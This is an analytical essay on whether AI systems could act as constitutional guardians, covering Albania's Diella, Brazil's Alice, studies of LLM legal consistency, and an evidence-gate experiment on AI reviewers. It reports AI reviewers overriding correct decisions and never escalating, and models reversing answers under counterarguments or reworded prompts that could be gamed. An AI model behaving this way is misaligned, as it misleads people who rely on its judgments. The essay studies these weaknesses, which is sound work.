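### Diella, a minister in name

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system whose digital avatar is a woman in traditional dress, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, describes its job as overseeing public procurement. Diella had begun as a chatbot. The National Agency for Information Society, a state body, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

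Rama promised to transfer procurement decisions to Diella gradually and said this would remove opportunities for bribery, as bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reported. But AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September under which Rama personally "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella, and concludes that the system was not really part of the government. The website AlbaniaVisit notes that Albanian procurement law gives tender decisions to commissions of human officials. Unless the law has changed, those commissions still decide.

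The appointment drew an immediate objection that it was unconstitutional. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj about this, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. The government replied through a speech that the avatar gave to parliament, arguing that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). No court seems to have ruled on the objection.

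Anila Bisha filed a different lawsuit in February 2026 over the use of her face and voice, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026). Bisha says her contract covered only a digital assistant on the government's online services platform. She asked the court to suspend Diella as a minister until it had decided the case, according to the Tirana Times.

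ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that by September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, the agency that developed it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. Later that month Rama was still promoting Diella at the United Nations General Assembly, and Zëri's *Rama* (2026) quotes him saying that Albania created it to make the state more accountable. The government does not appear to have published any count of tenders that Diella has flagged or stopped, so its rate of action cannot be calculated.

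People at the agency that builds and runs the software can take bribes, even if, as Rama argued, the software itself can't. Rama is also responsible for the software and leads the government whose contracts it is supposed to oversee. The bid-rigging allegations remain unproven, but even if they are false, an AI watchdog that reports to the prime minister is a poor check on him.

### Alice and Brazil's auditors

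Alice is a program that checks public tenders in Brazil. The Comptroller General's office (CGU), which audits the federal government from inside the executive branch, created it in 2015 and shared it a year later with the Federal Court of Accounts, the same court that Rosie's team had approached. The court is outside the executive and can order an agency to suspend a tender without the agency's agreement.

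Alice collects tender documents every day from official purchasing sites and the government gazette, and checks them against records of company ownership and past sanctions. It looks for around 40 types of risk, according to OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice*. Alice then emails alerts to auditors, who can often step in before an agency signs a contract. At that stage they only have to stop a payment, whereas Rosie's team was trying to get money back.

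Menezes (2022) studied the alerts at the Federal Court of Accounts from 2017 to 2020 and found that they had helped the court prevent about 291 million reais in improper spending. But the alerts rarely led to anyone being held accountable for fraud or corruption.

The auditors couldn't keep up with Alice's alerts either. A developer told Odilla that auditors had complained about overloaded inboxes, and that the court had too few staff to check every alert. Some alerts were also wrong. One in the Brazilian government's *Matriz de Evidências* concerned a rule that companies must hold a certain registration. Reviewers found that the buyer would ask for the registration only after awarding the contract, and that no bidder had been excluded because of it.

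At the CGU, Alice analysed 118,069 purchases in 2024, and auditors opened 206 preventive audits, Jornal Panorama Minas reported. That is about one audit for every 570 purchases, not every 570 alerts, since most purchases presumably raised no serious alert. The completed audits saved about 257 million reais. For 2025, CGU's *Relatório de Gestão 2025* credits Alice with contributing to 70 financial benefits worth 2.98 billion reais. These are the CGU's own figures, and it has an interest in reporting large benefits, but Dantas and Martins also found that the benefits exceeded the costs.

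Alice grew while Rosie faded, probably because auditors built Alice for work they already had to do and the state paid for it. Its growth has also changed who acts on its alerts. The CGU has connected it to the federal purchasing system so that managers can check their own tenders. In 2025 auditors at Brazil's defence ministry stopped treating its alerts as audit work and began using them to give advice. This is a sensible way to correct honest mistakes, but it would also give an early warning to an official who has rigged a tender.

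### Independence from the accused

| System | Who received the findings | Independent of those accused? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie | A department of the lower house | No | 62 answers to 587 requests, and no total for repayments |
| Zero Trust | Local party inspectors and officials' superiors | Doubtful, since local governments could switch the system off | 8,721 officials caught, most of whom kept their jobs |
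| Diella | The prime minister answers for the system | No | No published findings |
| Alice at the audit court | Federal Court of Accounts | Yes, when the accused work for the executive | About 291 million reais of spending prevented in four years |
| Alice at the CGU | Auditors inside the executive | Of the purchasing office, but not of the government | 206 audits and about 257 million reais saved in 2024 |

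Findings led to more action when they went to a body that was separate from the accused office and had its own powers. Independence may not be the only reason. Alice's alerts also concerned larger sums than Rosie's and, unlike Rosie's, arrived before the money was spent and went to auditors who had asked for them.

The CGU's results also suggest that a recipient doesn't always need to be independent of the whole government, since the CGU's auditors belong to the executive and still stopped purchases by other parts of it. But a minister loses little when an auditor cancels a tender for road repairs, whereas the president in the running example would have to face the voters. Auditors who can safely embarrass a purchasing office might be unwilling to defy the president who appoints their chief.

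The Federal Court of Accounts is the most useful comparison because it acted on Alice's alerts, while most of Rosie's could not reach it. Congress chooses six of the court's nine members, so it is less independent of the politicians Rosie flagged than of the ministries Alice checks. But the obstacle Rosie's team described was that its cases were too small under the court's rules.

A guardian's findings could fail in the same way even if they went to a fully independent body. If that body were a court that hears complaints only from people who have already suffered harm, the judges might agree that the president's decree is unlawful and still have to wait to rule until voters have missed the election.

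## Deciding what a ruling must prove before officials are bound by it

Even an independent body willing to act on a finding needs to know whether the finding is right. If a guardian whose rulings are binding condemns a lawful decree, it orders officials to disobey valid law. A low error rate can still produce many such orders, because most acts of government are lawful.

Suppose a government issues 1,000 decrees and regulations a year, and 20 of them break the constitution. A guardian that catches 95 percent of the breaches and wrongly condemns 5 percent of the lawful acts will condemn 19 unconstitutional acts and 49 lawful ones. Only 28 percent of its rulings against the government will be right. If it wrongly condemns just 0.5 percent of the lawful acts, or about five, then about 80 percent of those rulings will be right.

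How accurate the rulings must be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of rulings that are right, *B* the benefit of stopping a real breach and *C* the cost of blocking a lawful act. Binding rulings do more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* and *C* are equal, more than half of the rulings must be right, so 28 percent is far too low. If stopping a breach does four times as much good as a false alarm does harm, one in five is enough. But officials who know that most of a guardian's rulings are wrong will probably stop obeying it, so this lower threshold may not justify binding rulings even on postponed elections. Declarations leave the decree in force, so a guardian could issue them at a level of accuracy that would be reckless for annulments.

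### Whether AI systems give the same answer twice

Nobody has measured the error rate of an AI guardian, and many constitutional questions have no agreed answer to measure it against. The US Constitution's Third Amendment forbids quartering soldiers in a house in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, law professors Coan and Surden (2024) asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the amendment stops a state governor from moving into a private home. ChatGPT said it doesn't, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said it does, because the amendment protects homes against the government in general. Lawyers could defend the first reading from the amendment's wording and the second from its purpose.

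*Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), a longer article by the same authors, tested how GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus would decide two disputes that had reached the Supreme Court, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. Each model answered each question four times. One prompt named no method of interpretation, one asked for a liberal approach in which the constitution's meaning develops over time, and two asked for originalism, which ties the meaning to what the public understood when the text was adopted.

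The two models agreed on all eight answers, but their answers changed with the instructions. Given a short description of originalism, both models answered that the Constitution allows some bans on abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb. Given a longer description, which stressed how often the original meaning is unclear, both answered that it forbids all such bans. Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments that a first-year law student could make, and both models reversed themselves in all eight cases.

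Coan and Surden call this a simple illustration, not a robust experiment, and asking a model to rewrite its decision may itself have encouraged a reversal. But a president's lawyers would certainly send the guardian counterarguments. Coan and Surden also propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which AI moves the value judgments in constitutional law to another stage without removing them. For a guardian, one such stage is writing its instructions, so whoever chooses between the two descriptions of originalism partly decides the abortion case in advance.

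Nobody seems to have repeated this test on the models of late 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), which studied AI systems that grade other models' answers. It reports that these systems rarely changed their verdicts when researchers asked again, but often did when a user challenged them with a targeted argument. The tests did not involve law, but the pattern resembles what Coan and Surden found.

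Other researchers have varied the wording of the question. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found that the models' answers were unreliable, in ways that differed from model to model. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama et al., 2025) describes Choi's work and reports a similar finding of its own, that small changes to a question's format could reverse the legal conclusion. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) reports that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in other kinds of test came from how researchers scored the answers, but scoring explains less in a legal test where the model has to pick one of two sides.

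An AI may not give the same answer each time, even when the question is worded identically. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions from US cases on which the judges had disagreed. Each model answered each question twenty times with the randomness setting at zero, and the models still sometimes named different winners for the same question. Later systems may be steadier. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 16 AI graders averaged 0.943 out of 1 for consistency on a repeated test with an easier set of questions and 0.911 with a harder one. Many of the graders were more easily swayed by the order of the answers on the harder set, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less easily swayed.

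A designer could reduce this instability by running the guardian many times and issuing a ruling only when nearly all the runs agree. But consistent rulings can still be wrong. *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025) reports perfect consistency for Arbitrus, its authors' own system, on a small version of Choi's test, but a program that found every decree lawful would also score perfectly.

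### Whether the answers are right

AI systems have done best on questions with a definite legal answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but failed.

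Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), asked which state's law applied to a passenger injured in a car accident. GPT-5 followed the law in every case, whereas 61 federal judges made errors, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The study counts any departure from the law as an error, which is a little harsh on the judges because some versions of the case used a flexible standard that leaves room for discretion. In April 2026, Posner said this consistency might also be a weakness, because law students apply rules just as rigidly and few people would want them as judges (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Rigidity is mostly an advantage, though, for a guardian checking a term limit.

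Results are worse when the meaning of the text is in doubt. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal texts in eight federal appeals cases were ambiguous, and it disagreed with the court half the time. Eight cases are very few, and the model is old.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of recent models. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases and a yes-or-no question about each. With no further information, the models agreed with the Court 91 percent of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer would have matched it in only 57 percent of cases. But the researchers attribute the high score mostly to recall, because the models had probably seen the decisions in training. A guardian reviewing a new decree could not rely on recall,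 because no court would have ruled on the decree yet.

Zheng and colleagues then gave the models a profile of an unnamed justice's legal philosophy and asked how that justice would decide. For justices who had dissented, the share of correct answers rose from 9 to 41 percent. Claude Opus 5's share rose from 3 to 49 percent. A leading model of 2026 can therefore reach opposite results on the same facts when given a different philosophy. This differs from the weakness that Coan and Surden found, because here the models were following instructions.

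In autumn 2026, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska issued two orders on the dismissal of Bogdan Święczkowski and Bartłomiej Sochański from the leadership of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. In a small trial, the news site naTemat.pl gave both orders to Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4.0 Argon, as described in its article *AI oceniło podstawę prawną zmian w TK. Werdykt tylko pogłębia kryzys prawny*. It prompted them to check every cited provision against official sources, separate fact from interpretation, and point out where the answer depended on a disputed reading.

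Gemini took about two minutes and Claude a little over ten, and their assessments of the individual provisions differed. Under Gemini's reading of one provision, the tribunal's longest-serving judge may stand in for the president only when the president and vice-president are actually unable to act, and may not remove them. Anyone can confirm in the official journal that the provision exists and is in force. But the two sides in Poland were arguing about whether it allowed the dismissals, and a second AI opinion did not settle that.

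*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, and found that the judges' sentences varied much more than the models'. A designer therefore can't reject an AI guardian just because its answers vary. But people can question a human judge about a ruling and appeal it on known grounds, whereas an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

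### An experiment with an evidence gate

A designer who can't yet trust the guardian's judgment could bind officials only to findings they can check. One way to do this is an evidence gate, a rule that makes a reviewer's finding binding only if it comes with a specified kind of proof. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested such a rule on AI systems that review other AI systems' decisions.

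In Ali's tasks, one AI agent proposes one of seven options. It has to satisfy a protected rule first and then choose the option with the greatest overall benefit among those that comply. A second AI system reviews the proposal with the same information. Every proposal is in one of three states:

- **Correct:** it obeys the protected rule and is the best option that does.
- **Violation:** it breaks the protected rule.
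- **Compliant but suboptimal:** it obeys the rule, but a better compliant option exists.

Ali applied two rules to the same review. Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision as long as a computer can read it. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation takes effect only if the reviewer submits a record showing that the proposal breaks the protected rule and that the replacement obeys it. A program checks the record against the data, so the reviewer can't pass the gate just by asserting a violation. The review is identical under both rules, so any difference in outcome comes from the reviewer's authority, not its ability.

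The reviewers were two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In the spatial-policy tasks, seven imaginary groups each preferred a different policy, and the chosen policy could not be too far from what one protected group wanted. In the portfolio tasks, the models chose among sets of public projects that had to stay within a budget and reach enough people in a protected group. There were 96 tasks of each kind, and Ali tested every task in all three states.

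The table shows how replacing broad override with the gate changed the share of decisions that were the best compliant option, in percentage points.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct | Violation | Compliant but suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial policy | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial policy | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

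With broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct spatial-policy proposals with worse ones. With the gate, none were replaced this way, because a reviewer can't validly prove a violation that doesn't exist. The gate also stopped reviewers from improving proposals that were compliant but not the best. The loss was small in the spatial-policy tasks, where reviewers seldom found the best option anyway, and large in the portfolio tasks. As Ali points out, the direction of these effects follows from the rules, so the experiment's contribution is to measure their size.

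The alternative of telling the reviewer to leave good proposals alone was unreliable in Ali's test. Ali gave two models 48 correct proposals and 48 violations, and let them retain each proposal, replace it, or escalate the case if they couldn't verify the comparison. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained 19 of the violations. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals and made every one worse, and three of its replacements broke the protected rule. Neither model ever escalated. A designer who relied on instructions alone would have got a guardian that intervened too rarely with Qwen and too often with Mistral.

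### How the mix of cases changes the result

Whether the gate helps overall depends on how common each state is. Ali weights each effect by the share of proposals in that state and adds them up:

overall effect = (share correct × effect on correct) + (share in violation × effect on violations) + (share suboptimal × effect on suboptimal).

Take Qwen's portfolio results. If the three states are equally common, the overall effect is

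(59.4 − 2.1 − 51.0) / 3 = +2.1 points,

which is too small to distinguish from zero with this many tasks. If 80 percent of proposals are correct and the other two states make up 10 percent each, it is

0.8 × 59.4 − 0.1 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 51.0 = +42.2 points.

If instead 80 percent of the proposals are compliant but suboptimal and the other two states make up 10 percent each, the gate loses about 35 points. When there are no violations, the gate breaks even for Qwen once 46 percent of the proposals are correct. Mistral was much better at improving portfolios, so for Mistral the gate breaks even at 68 percent.

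A constitutional guardian has a different job from Ali's reviewers. A constitution requires only that a policy be lawful, so a guardian that replaced a lawful tax decree with a wiser one would be governing. Many of the improvements lost because of the gate are changes that a guardian has no right to make. The share of decisions that obeyed the protected rule is therefore a more relevant measure, and the gate did better on it. In the portfolio tasks with an equal mix, the gate raised that share by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

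In constitutional review, the gate's main drawback is that it would stop the guardian from issuing a binding ruling against a real decree that satisfies every rule a program could check but breaches one that needs judgment. Ali's tasks could not measure this because every violation in them was a matter of arithmetic.

The experiment also used two small models on invented tasks with seven clear-cut options, and in some tests the same model made and reviewed the proposals. The best models of late 2026 might turn far fewer correct proposals into wrong ones under broad override. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a guardian, but the formula can be, once somebody has measured the guardian's own effects.

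### Rules that a record can settle

Coan and Surden place legal questions on a spectrum. Deadlines and age limits are near one end, where the law leaves little choice, and contested questions of social policy are near the other. The table applies this spectrum to a guardian.

| Question | Record that helps | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Has the president's term ended? | The date of taking office and the length of the term | Whether any exception applies |
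| Did an amendment get the two-thirds it needed? | The official count of votes | Very little |
| Did the legislature approve the emergency in time? | The vote and its date | Whether the emergency is real |
| Is a curfew proportionate? | Figures on infections | How much freedom an epidemic justifies taking away |
| Does a law treat people equally? | The text and figures on its effects | Which differences between people should count |

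Even trained lawyers find it hard to classify a court opinion's view of equal treatment. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators read each opinion and say whether it favoured treating everyone the same or correcting existing disadvantages. Any two annotators agreed only 51 percent of the time, compared with more than 76 percent on whether an opinion followed a law's text or its purpose. The annotators were only describing the judges' views, and choosing between those views would presumably be harder.

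In the running example, the proof would list the date the president took office, the length of a term, and the new election date, with an official source for each. The police commander could verify the subtraction without trusting the guardian, although people often accept a machine's output without checking it. The proof would also need an entry for any exception the president claims, including the emergency power.

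The constitution's wording determines whether the guardian can complete that entry. If elections may be postponed "in an emergency", no record can settle whether that condition was met, so the finding doesn't bind anyone. If they may be postponed only after two-thirds of the legislature has voted for it, the guardian can look for the vote. The president's party is 30 seats short of two-thirds, so unless enough other members have joined it, there is no such vote and the finding is binding. But in a real war, the legislature might be unable to meet, and the guardian would have to rule against a delay that nearly everyone wanted.

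### Breaches disguised as questions of judgment

A president who knows which rules the guardian can check will try to break the others. Instead of postponing the election, the president could close polling stations in opposition districts for safety reasons, disqualify the main rival over a tax investigation, or cut the electoral commission's budget, citing austerity. Someone has to weigh the justification for each measure. The president's lawyers could also test different wordings on a similar AI model until one passed. Purushothama and colleagues warn that interested parties could exploit the models' sensitivity to how a question is formatted.

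This objection is serious, and it also shows a limit of Ali's formula, which treats the mix of cases as fixed. Nobody had designed the proposals that reviewers faced in the experiment to get past the gate, but a president can move breaches out of the category where the gate works. The formula also counts every case equally, so one stolen election would barely change the total.

Constitutional drafters can reduce the problem by writing rules about results, which are harder to disguise than reasons. A rule could require every district to have at least as many polling stations as at the last election unless the electoral commission agrees to fewer. The guardian would then only have to count them, and officials who cited safety would have to persuade the commission. A similar rule could protect the commission's budget. But drafters can't foresee every method, and a long list of rigid rules would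 catch honest officials who closed a polling station in a flooded school.

Some of the most effective ways for executives to expand their power break no checkable rule. Turkey's voters approved the 2010 changes to the Constitutional Court in a referendum, so there would have been no violation for an evidence gate to certify. Because the executives Bermeo describes act mostly through votes and legal decrees, the gate probably covers only a minority of their actions, though that minority includes some of the boldest, such as staying in office after a term ends.

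For the rest, the guardian could still publish its finding as a declaratory ruling that the government must respond to, or send the case to a human court that must decide quickly. Ali suggests, but did not test, a similar division in which a reviewer acts alone on verifiable violations and passes other changes to a person or another vote. The president's safety argument would then delay a binding ruling, but the public would still see the finding.

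Somebody also has to decide whether each finding is a matter of record or of judgment. A government would call every breach a question of judgment, and an overconfident guardian might call every breach a matter of record. It is probably safest for the constitution itself to list the checkable rules and the records that prove each breach, so that a finding without those records can't bind officials. The list then becomes as important as the guardian, because Ali notes that a gate built on an incomplete rule can protect the wrong objective "very reliably". If the list covered the election date but not the polling stations, the president could hold the vote on time with half of the stations closed.

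## Choosing the officials who carry out rulings

Even a ruling with complete proof has no effect until somebody acts on it. The table lists five acts a ruling may need and shows how each applies to the postponed election in the running example.

| Act | Who would do it | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the ruling | The editor of the official gazette | The ruling may have no legal effect |
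| Withholding money | The treasury, asked to pay for troops who will close polling stations | The troops go unpaid, as the ruling requires |
| Refusing an order | The police commander | The polling stations stay open, as the ruling requires |
| Certifying an election | The electoral commission | Nobody has officially won, and the president stays |
| Making an arrest | Police officers with a warrant | An official who defies the ruling stays free |

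### Refusing to act and taking action

The treasury and the police commander can carry out the ruling by doing nothing, but for the other three acts, doing nothing defeats it. This matters because inaction is usually the safest choice for a frightened official. A commander who never closes a polling station can blame an unclear order, and so can an editor who never publishes a ruling.

A designer should therefore try to make the president, rather than the guardian, depend on people's active help. The running example does the opposite, since the election fails if the commission simply prints no ballots. The constitution could require the treasury to hand over the election money a year in advance, before any dispute. It could also end the president's authority on the last day of the term, whether or not an election had taken place. From then on, the president would need officials to obey someone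 who no longer held office.

In Hungary, some Constitutional Court rulings work because an official withholds a routine act. The statute that governs the court, *2011. évi CLI. törvény az Alkotmánybíróságról* (2011), bars anyone from promulgating a bill that the court has reviewed in advance and found unconstitutional. It also allows the Speaker of parliament to sign certain resolutions only after the court has cleared them.

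The court has less power when the breach is a missing law, because it can only call on the responsible body to act by a deadline. Domány (2026), in *Van olyan alkotmánybírósági döntés, amelyet 2013 óta nem hajtott végre a parlament*, reported in July that parliament had not carried out 14 of the court's decisions, one of them since 2013. Some of the delay may be innocent, since writing a law takes more work than signing a document, but the rulings still aren't carried out.

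### Duties and powers to decide

Some officials have a duty that leaves them no discretion, while others have a power to decide. Publishing a ruling is normally a duty, because the editor has no authority to question whether the judges were right. A police commander uses a power when deciding how many officers to send to a polling station, because the right number depends on conditions that day.

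Officials sometimes act as if they may refuse a task the law requires of them. In June 2022 the three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines, although they could not identify a specific error in the count. The state's Supreme Court ordered them to certify the result, and two of the three then did.

A duty can also bind an official whose own job is at stake. In July 2026 Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, signed a constitutional amendment that ended his own term. He criticised the amendment but called signing it an obligation (Shelton, *Hungary's president signs amendment ending his own term*, 2026). A Hungarian president can't ask the Constitutional Court to review an amendment's substance, so Sulyok said he had no constitutional means of challenging it (XpatLoop, *Sulyok Signs Amendment that Ends His Mandate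 as Hungarian President*, 2026). He also had little to gain by refusing, since a two-thirds majority in parliament wanted him removed.

If no official had discretion over whether to carry out a ruling, nobody could lawfully stop a mistaken one. Giving every official that discretion, however, would leave the president with many people to pressure. A reasonable compromise is to make mechanical steps such as publication mandatory and to give discretion to a few officials whom the public can identify.

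### Poland's unpublished judgments

Poland's constitution requires the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments to be published immediately in the journal that published the law under review. For Acts of parliament, this is the Journal of Laws, which the prime minister issues. A judgment takes effect on the day it is published.

On 9 March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down an entire law, passed the previous December, that had changed how the Tribunal worked. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights' *New chapter of constitutional crisis in Poland* describes the law's rules as intended to paralyse the court. Members of the government said they would not publish the judgment, and a spokesman confirmed this a few days later. Fox News' *Poland still refuses to honor constitutional court ruling* noted that the refusal prevented the judgment from becoming binding.

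The government claimed that this and later judgments had procedural errors and no legal basis, according to a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. The Tribunal had reviewed the December law without following the procedures in that law. This raises a real legal question, because a court that must obey a law while judging it may be unable to strike down a law designed to stop it from working. But the constitution didn't make the prime minister responsible for settling that question. By refusing to publish the judgments, the government turned its duty to publish them into a power to decide which were valid.

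It was also hard to find anyone who had formally refused to publish the judgement. Poland's human rights commissioner asked Jolanta Rusiniak, head of the Government Legislation Centre, for the legal basis of the refusal. She replied that she could not answer because she had issued no decision refusing publication, and that the prime minister was the responsible authority. The exchange appears in the commissioner's *The Government Legislation Centre responds as to why the judgement*.

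Other institutions objected but could not publish the judgment themselves. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the government's refusal to publish it contrary to the rule of law, according to the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights. In April 2016 the judges of Poland's Supreme Court resolved that a law lost its presumption of constitutionality as soon as the Tribunal announced a judgment against it, even if the judgment was not published. The government published the March judgment in 2018, with a note that the Tribunal had issued it in breach of the law. By then parliament had replaced the law that the judgment concerned.

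Non-publication continued under Poland's next government, which has disregarded the Tribunal's rulings since March 2024, arguing that the Tribunal now includes judges whom an earlier parliament appointed unlawfully (Poland Insight, 2026). Mijal (2026), in *Consequences of the Lack of Promulgation of the Judgement*, calls non-publication a persistent practice that leaves the binding force of judgments in question. In September 2025 the Tribunal decided a case about *The Prime Minister's exclusive power to issue the Journal of Laws* (2025), where any ruling against that power would have depended on the prime minister to publish it.

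In the running example, a president who controlled the gazette could stop the guardian at this early step. The president could accurately tell the police commander that no ruling was in force, so the commander would never have to choose between a ruling and a decree.

### Hungary's two gazettes

Since 1 January 2026, Hungary's Constitutional Court has published its main decisions only in its own gazette. They previously appeared in *Magyar Közlöny*, the official gazette. An annulled law lapses on the day after the court publishes its decision. In *Az Alkotmánybíróság 2/2026. (V. 12.) AB határozata* (2026), for example, the judges annulled parts of a government decree and ordered publication in the court's gazette. The decree concerned the solidarity contributions that municipalities pay, according to Sándor Palace, the office of Hungary's president. The annulment applied from the day those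 parts came into force, and no minister had to sign or print anything for it to take effect.

A new Hungarian government took office in May 2026 and proposed in July to move publication of the Constitutional Court's decisions back to the official gazette, *Magyar Közlöny*. The *Indokolás*, the explanatory note to the draft, calls the court's separate gazette an unjustified duplication. Népszava's *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés* (2026) reported that, under the draft, an annulled law would lapse on the day after the decision appeared in the official gazette. The version of the statute in force from 26 August still named the court's own gazette.

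The publication rule would make annulments depend on a gazette outside the court, which was the weak point in Poland. The government argues, sensibly, that people should be able to find all changes to the law in one place. CMS's *Hungary unveils operational reforms for Constitutional Court*, a law firm's summary, describes the whole package as a move towards independence, and other parts of it do let the judges choose their own president. Nothing suggests that Hungary's new government plans to withhold rulings, but a later government might use the publication rule to do so.

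A designer could have rulings appear in the official gazette for convenience but take legal effect when the guardian posts them on its own site. This would remove human control over a step that needs no judgment. But nobody could then hold back a mistaken ruling at publication, so the officials with discretion would have to act at a later step.

### South Korea in December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get inside, and at about one in the morning all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end it. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

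Soldiers could have prevented that vote. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that various commanders refused orders during the crisis, which "probably prevented a greater catastrophe". One army colonel later testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the vote had happened quickly partly because citizens resisted and partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

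Officials defeated a ruling in Poland and President Yoon in South Korea by failing to act. The Polish government only had to leave the ruling out of the official journal, whereas Yoon needed many people, from generals to the soldiers at the National Assembly's doors, to carry out difficult orders within a few hours.

Arresting Yoon required officials to act, and this proved much harder. On 3 January 2025 investigators went to the presidential residence with a court warrant, but presidential guards blocked them for hours until the investigators left. They returned on 15 January with far more police. This time most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested him.

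South Korea is encouraging evidence for relying on human officials to carry out rulings, but it is one case, and no court had ruled on martial law that night. The officers had to judge the orders themselves, with the Assembly's vote and live television to help them. A guardian could have published a finding before the troops reached the building, which might have made refusal easier for officers who already had doubts. The finding would probably have done little to sway officers who supported Yoon. This check also depends on officers who can refuse, and Forethought warns that AI systems may replace them.

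### How many officials should have to agree

Suppose three officials can carry out a ruling. Each decides independently, carrying out a correct ruling with probability 0.7 and a mistaken one with probability 0.2. These are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for a guardian. The chance that the ruling takes effect depends on *p*, the probability that one official acts, and on how many officials must act.

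| Rule | Formula | Correct rulings carried out | Mistaken rulings carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single official decides | *p* | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Any one of three is enough | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ | 97.3% | 48.8% |
| Two of three must act | 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| All three must act | *p*³ | 34.3% | 0.8% |

Requiring two of three officials to carry out a ruling, rather than relying on one, allows more correct rulings and about half as many mistaken ones to take effect. This is because each official, using their own judgment, is more likely than not to make the right choice. If the president frightened the officials so much that each carried out only 40 percent of correct rulings, the two-of-three rule would do worse than a single official, with only 35.2 percent of correct rulings taking effect.

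The officials can also block some of the guardian's mistaken rulings. In the earlier example of a guardian with a 5 percent false alarm rate, only 28 percent of its rulings against the government were right. Out of 100 such rulings, officials under the two-of-three rule would carry out about 22 of the 28 correct ones and 7 or 8 of the 72 mistaken ones. Three-quarters of the rulings that took effect would be right. If any one official could carry out a ruling alone, 27 correct rulings and 35 mistaken ones would take effect.

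The number of officials who must agree to an act should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Publishing a declaratory ruling by mistake does little damage, so one willing official should be enough. A wrongful arrest is much harder to undo, so a designer might reasonably require all three officials to agree. Forethought similarly suggests that requiring several people's authorisation for autonomous weapons would make it harder to turn them on domestic opponents.

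### When every step needs a different official

The designer can't always choose the rule. In the running example, the election can go ahead only if the commission, the treasury and the police all act, so under the same assumptions a correct ruling succeeds only 34.3 percent of the time.

Substitutes help a great deal here. Suppose that each of the three steps has a second official who can do the job if the first refuses, and that this official is just as independent. The chance that a step happens after a correct ruling rises from 0.7 to

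1 − 0.3² = 0.91,

and the chance that all three happen is 0.91³, or 75.4 percent. After a mistaken ruling, the chance for each step is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the chance for all three is 4.7 percent. Six officials arranged like this do better on both counts than a single official who controls everything.

The same arithmetic lowers a president's chances when an order needs several people to carry it out. If an unlawful order needs three officers to obey it, and each refuses with probability 0.7, the order succeeds only 2.7 percent of the time. A president can improve those odds by replacing officers who refuse.

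### When one president controls all three

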